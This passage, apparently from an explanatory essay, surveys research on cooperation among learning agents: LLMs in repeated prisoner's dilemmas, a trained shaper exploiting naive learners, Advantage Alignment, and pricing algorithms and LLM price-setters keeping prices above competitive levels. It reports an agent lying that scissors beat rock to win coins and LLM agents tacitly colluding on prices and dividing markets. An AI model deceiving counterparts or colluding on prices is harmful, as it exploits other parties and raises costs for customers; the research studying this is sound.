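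de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against extortionate and generous zero-determinant programs. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated much more with the generous programs, as the students did in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. The reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied even more on how the opponent played and on its reputation. In the last round, some kept cooperating and others consistently defected.

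To check whether the models understood the payoffs, de Melo and colleagues added a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. The newer models almost always cooperated, but the older ones cooperated less reliably, so some of the older models' defection in the prisoner's dilemma may have come from misunderstanding the payoffs. Neither 2026 study let the models' weights change, so neither shows whether an extortioner could train a language model to cooperate.

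### Famous games and sensitive prompts

Because the prisoner's dilemma is well known, a model may recognise it and repeat advice from its training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. But a model can still apply a famous strategy to a new opponent. Gemini produced one rationale that mentioned the repeated prisoner's dilemma by name and recommended tit-for-tat because it had proved effective there. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels, which makes the game harder to recognise, although a model can still identify it from the payoffs.

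Some findings hold when the wording changes. Akata and colleagues varied the order and names of the options, the units of payoff and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. Telling it that other players sometimes make mistakes made it cooperate again. This change may be reasonable, because a possible mistake is a good reason to forgive.

The same model can cooperate at very different rates in different studies. Li and Shirado found that Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 single-round games, but in Affonso's ten-round games its cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5 per cent in any round, including the first. The prospect of nine more rounds should make cooperation more attractive, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers presented the game. Because cooperation rates depend on the prompt as well as the model, comparisons within one study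 are safer than comparisons between studies.

Details that don't change the payoffs can also affect cooperation. De Melo and colleagues showed the models a picture of the opponent's face after each round. Taken together, the older models and the human comparison group cooperated 55 per cent of the time when the face showed pleasure at mutual cooperation, and 44 per cent when it showed pleasure at exploiting them.

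The amount of history in the prompt also has a large effect. In a repeated trust game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout, answering without explicit reasoning, cooperated 10 per cent of the time with no history, 54 per cent with one past round and 10 per cent with eighty. The kind of history matters too. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 50 GPT-5 agents to forecast how many of them would join an activity that became more valuable as more took part. A longer record brought their forecasts closer together if past prices had risen or fallen steadily, but not if prices had swung back and forth.

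### Models that keep learning

Further training changes the results much more than wording does. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on 20-round games. In the baseline, two naive learners each saw the rules and the previous round, and updated their weights after every game to increase their own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, all five training runs ended in mutual defection, with each player earning 1.00 point a round.

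The researchers then replaced one learner with a shaper trained by their method, ShapeLLM, which builds on M-FOS. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and, like the learning-aware agents described earlier, updated its weights only after a series of games, in this case five. After training, each pair played 100 games, and the scores per round, averaged over the training runs, were:

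| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The scores in the prisoner's dilemma fit payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, a fixed extortioner could approach at most 3.67 points a round. The shaper exceeded this limit and pushed its opponent's score far below 1, as M-FOS did with a naive learner. The shaper cooperated at first and then reduced its cooperation in stages, while the opponent kept cooperating. The opponent may have continued because it had almost stopped defecting and so got little evidence of what defection would earn.

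In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a summary of past play but kept its ordinary training. It didn't learn to shape its opponent, so the summary alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. The shaper also succeeded when its opponent started out cooperating about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time.

However, these naive learners were weak opponents. In matching pennies, the learner ended up losing almost every round, whereas a no-regret learner's average loss would shrink towards zero. The result shows that a small model under ordinary training is easy to exploit, but it doesn't show that every learning method is easy to exploit.

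Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hares. The shaper led its partner to hunt the stag, and self-interest was enough for it to do so because both players do best with the same outcome.

The researchers also got cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but only after changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. They also tried rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, which changed the game's equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected.

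### Training a model to reciprocate

Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't pair two shapers or look for an agent that a shaper couldn't exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train such an agent. They first confirmed that ordinary training produces poor results for several families of open models. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the game's name removed and the moves labelled A and B, the models began with some cooperation and lost it during training, so cooperative habits from earlier training don't protect a model from this outcome.

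Their remedy was Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each move. A move's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment instead uses

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

Here A² is the advantage of the agent's move for the other player, the sum runs over the earlier rounds k, γ gives less weight to older rounds, and β sets the strength of the extra term. This term trains the agent to reciprocate good and bad treatment. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and training favours moves that help the other player. If it has done worse, training favours moves that hurt the other player.

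Copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct earned 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma with this term and 1.0 without it. So Lee and colleagues' failure to reproduce the method's earlier result in this game doesn't mean the method can't work there.

Piche and colleagues also designed Trust-and-Split, a game with conversation. In each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The players exchange messages, then propose how to divide ten coins. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. In the table, the "selfish" agent was trained on its own payoff, the "joint" agent on the sum of both payoffs, and the "reciprocal" agent with Advantage Alignment.

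| Pair | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two joint agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two reciprocal agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and joint | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Reciprocal agents earn less with each other than joint agents do, but selfish agents gain little from them. If we put these averages into the replicator equation, reciprocal agents replace selfish ones once they make up about 10 per cent of the population. The scores varied considerably between training runs, so this threshold is only approximate.

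The researchers then held one player's weights fixed and trained a new selfish agent against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, the new agent began to take the larger share after about 50 training steps. It sometimes did so by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against a fixed reciprocal agent, the new agent found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate.

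Neither its size nor its fixed weights protected the larger model. Fixed weights also didn't protect the frozen agent in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. The reciprocal agent was safer because its responses made cooperation the best reply. Prompting an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat also worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but didn't produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split.

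The training method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in selfish play. When Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo 3 7B, in Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires knowing how well the other agent is doing, information that rival companies would have little reason to reveal.

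## Evidence from markets with pricing algorithms

Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and online shops and petrol stations now use programs that learn. Pricing is a repeated game because rivals set prices, see what the others charge and set prices again. These markets therefore offer the best chance to see how learning software plays such a game for real money.

Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 168 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Their profits per period are:

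| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 56 | 6,272 | 6,272 |
| 84 | 84 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
| 63 | 84 | 7,938 | 5,292 |

The competitive price is 56, where each firm's price is the best reply to the other's. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 84. If both firms charge 84, either can gain 882 in one period by cutting its price to 63, so the high price lasts only if the rival responds to the cut. Each later period in which both charge 56 costs the undercutter 784, so two such periods outweigh the gain if the firms are patient. By the folk theorem, patient firms could sustain many prices in this way.

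Economists call it collusion when firms keep prices high together, and tacit collusion if the firms never communicate. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it largely fails to cover programs that learn on their own to keep prices high.

### Q-learning agents in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn this by trial and error. Each simulated firm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. The table had 225 rows, one for each pair of prices the two firms might have charged in the last period, and 15 columns, one for each price the firm could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the firm's total future profit, with later profits counting for less. After charging price a in situation s, the program earned a profit π, reached a new situation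 s′ and updated one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the weight on new information, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight on the next period's profits. The program first chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest estimate. It was a naive learner because it treated the rival's last price as just another feature of its situation. Calvano and colleagues note that some versions of Q-learning without memory behave approximately like the replicator equation with added mutation.

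On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 the monopoly profit, pairs of firms ended up between 70 and 90. In the most closely studied setting, profits reached 85 with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four. Programs that had no record of past prices, or gave little weight to future profits, set nearly competitive prices. We would expect this if the high prices depended on punishment.

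The researchers tested directly for punishment by forcing one firm to cut its price for a single period. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by lowering its price to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first firm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

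The naive learners in the earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments could also react to the previous round, but they ended up defecting. A short memory is therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and how a program learns also matters.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

A pricing algorithm may keep its price high because its rival would retaliate against a cut, or because it has never learned that a cut would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion.

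Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among programs that had no memory or counted only current profits. Such programs can't genuinely collude. Calvano and colleagues traced the high prices to how the programs explored. Their profit estimates all started too high, so trying a price lowered its estimate and led the program to try another, but this stopped once the estimates matched the actual profits. With a production cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, memoryless programs that explored at random instead nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a related result, that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices once experimentation ends, and classes this as spurious collusion.

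Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, questioned whether the original programs had learned to punish either. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market, switched off learning and ran several tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one firm to cut its price | The rival cuts its price in 1,013 pairs |
| Force one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cuts its price in 960 pairs |
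| Calculate the profit from a one-period cut | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Calculate the best plan against the partner | Raises profit by 17.5% on average |
| Match firms from different pairs | The rise above the competitive price shrinks by 80% |

In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same long-run pattern from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance. The response to a price rise is harder to interpret. Calvano and colleagues had already discussed it in their 2023 paper, where they noted that some genuine punishment strategies also respond to price rises but found it puzzling that programs should learn this by trial and error.

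The gain of 17.5 per cent is stronger evidence against the punishment account, because it means that a firm that knew its rival's table and planned ahead could exploit the trained program, at least until the program started learning again. Calvano and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that exploiting it would gain a firm little. In about half of their pairs, each firm's strategy was a best reply to the other's, and the average loss from suboptimal play was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute these figures, but they say the loss covers a single step, while their own figure compares complete plans.

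That can't be the whole explanation, because at least one firm could do better against its partner in 1,023 of their 1,024 pairs. Differences in training may also have contributed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed two million steps and restarted play every 10,000 steps, while Calvano and colleagues trained without restarts until behaviour stabilised. The later study repeated its tests on only five pairs trained in the original way.

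In both studies, high prices emerge reliably and the simplest price cut rarely pays. The evidence that no cut would pay is much weaker.

Slow learning is a separate problem. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods in one typical setting, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a more efficient kind of learning program can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same rate. In 36 per cent of Frick's simulations, the programs learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, a profitable deviation typically gained only hundredths of a per cent.

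### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time, so researchers have unusually complete records. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study how the software affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

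The records don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred this from changes in four measures of pricing behaviour: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

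Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a new manager might buy software and raise margins for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that brands help their stations pay for new technology. This reduces the influence of individual managers on the estimate, which could still include the effect of another change that the brand made at the same time.

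Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the paper's four authors, put the average increase in margins at roughly 15 per cent in a shorter article with the same title. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. Better forecasts of demand can't easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped stations without rivals and stations that were the only adopter in their market.

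Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to answer a rise. The researchers identified adopters partly by their faster responses, so some increase in quick responses was expected. The difference between cuts and rises is better evidence because this method doesn't explain it.

In a 2021 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported that margins began to rise only about a year after all stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. The delay suggests that the algorithms had to learn to keep prices high. But they can't have learned from nothing, as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did, because a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes in a year, too few to learn that way. According to Clark and Ershov, commercial algorithms first train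 on historical data, which could shorten the process.

### Online retailers that react at different speeds

Prices can also rise without punishment or learning if one firm can change its price faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023) studied this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, using hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sundays.

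The faster retailers responded to the slower ones. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for it 13 and 34 per cent more often than usual. The fastest retailer was also the cheapest. The daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more for the same products, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more.

The two firms in the opening example show why a difference in speed raises prices. Suppose the slow firm sets its price once a week and the fast firm's software then immediately sets the most profitable reply, which is 42 plus a quarter of the slow firm's price:

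| | Slow firm | Fast firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price when both choose at the same time | 56 | 56 |
| Profit | 6,272 | 6,272 |
| Price when the fast firm reacts | 60 | 57 |
| Profit | 6,300 | 6,498 |

The slow firm knows that the fast firm will partly follow any price rise, so it raises its price to 60. The slow firm gets its Stackelberg value, but the fast firm gains more by slightly undercutting it. Software makes the fast firm's reaction credible because it applies the firm's pricing rule automatically.

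In collusion, each firm gives up a profitable price cut because it expects retaliation. Here, the fast firm always charges its most profitable price, and a price cut by the slow firm would be unprofitable. The slow firm can find the higher price either by anticipating its rival's reaction or, without any model of its rival, by trying both prices for a week and keeping the better one. The fast firm needs no theory of mind either, and it earns more than the slow firm even if the slow firm predicts it perfectly.

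Brown and MacKay show that if both firms use automatic pricing rules, prices as high as under full collusion can be an equilibrium, with rules that are simple linear functions of the rival's price. But badly chosen rules can produce absurd prices. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's price. Each round raised the prices by about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

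In a 2021 draft, Brown and MacKay estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised the five retailers' average prices by 5 per cent and their profits by 10 per cent. These estimates come from comparing the observed market with a simulated one in which all the retailers set prices at the same time, so they depend on the model of demand. The link between speed and low prices rests on only five firms. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs weren't the main reason for the price differences, but another possible reason is that customers are willing to pay more at the slower retailers.

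### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model saw all past prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. The researchers told it to maximise long-term profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that its competitor was also a computer program. Pairs of models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In an August 2026 version, the researchers report the same result for GPT-5.2 and for markets where firms use different algorithms.

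Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. Models given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars.

To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. Payne and Alloui-Cros's study of written reasons had no such direct test. The result shows that concern about a rival's reaction can keep prices high, although the model may have picked up that concern from its training data instead of working it out from the game.

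The prices fit a pattern of reward and punishment: a model responded to low prices with low prices of its own for several periods, and the response weakened over time. Language models can also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models choosing how much of several products to sell divided the market without explicit instructions to collude.

Fish and colleagues compare their results with a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu. Managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated the gains from undercutting, got into more price wars and earned less. Better reasoning about pricing can therefore help firms cooperate, which means higher prices for customers.

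There is still little evidence on commercial use. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These firms may differ from others in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that AI caused the faster growth.

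### Which algorithm does each firm run?

Researchers can see market prices but not the programs that set them, which is the main gap in the data. In Germany, they had to infer even whether a petrol station used pricing software. They couldn't tell whether two neighbouring stations used the same program, or whether either program accounted for how its rival would react.

Several explanations fit the rise in margins. If a single fast station could raise prices on its own, as in Brown and MacKay's model, margins should also have risen where only one station adopted a pricing algorithm, and they didn't. Brown and MacKay suggest that the German result may reflect either collusion or a market in which both firms commit to automatic reactions. Clark and Ershov also raise the possibility that competitors buy the same software from a supplier that uses data from all of them to coordinate their prices.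 In that case, neither station's program would need to learn anything about its rival.

Clark and Ershov propose a census of pricing software to find out which programs competitors use. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the programs and test them in simulated markets. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs lost most of their coordination when matched with unfamiliar partners, so an authority that tested one firm's program against a new opponent might see nearly competitive prices even if the program kept prices high with its usual rival. The authority would need to test the actual competitors' programs together and look for the most profitable deviation, not just try a brief price cut.
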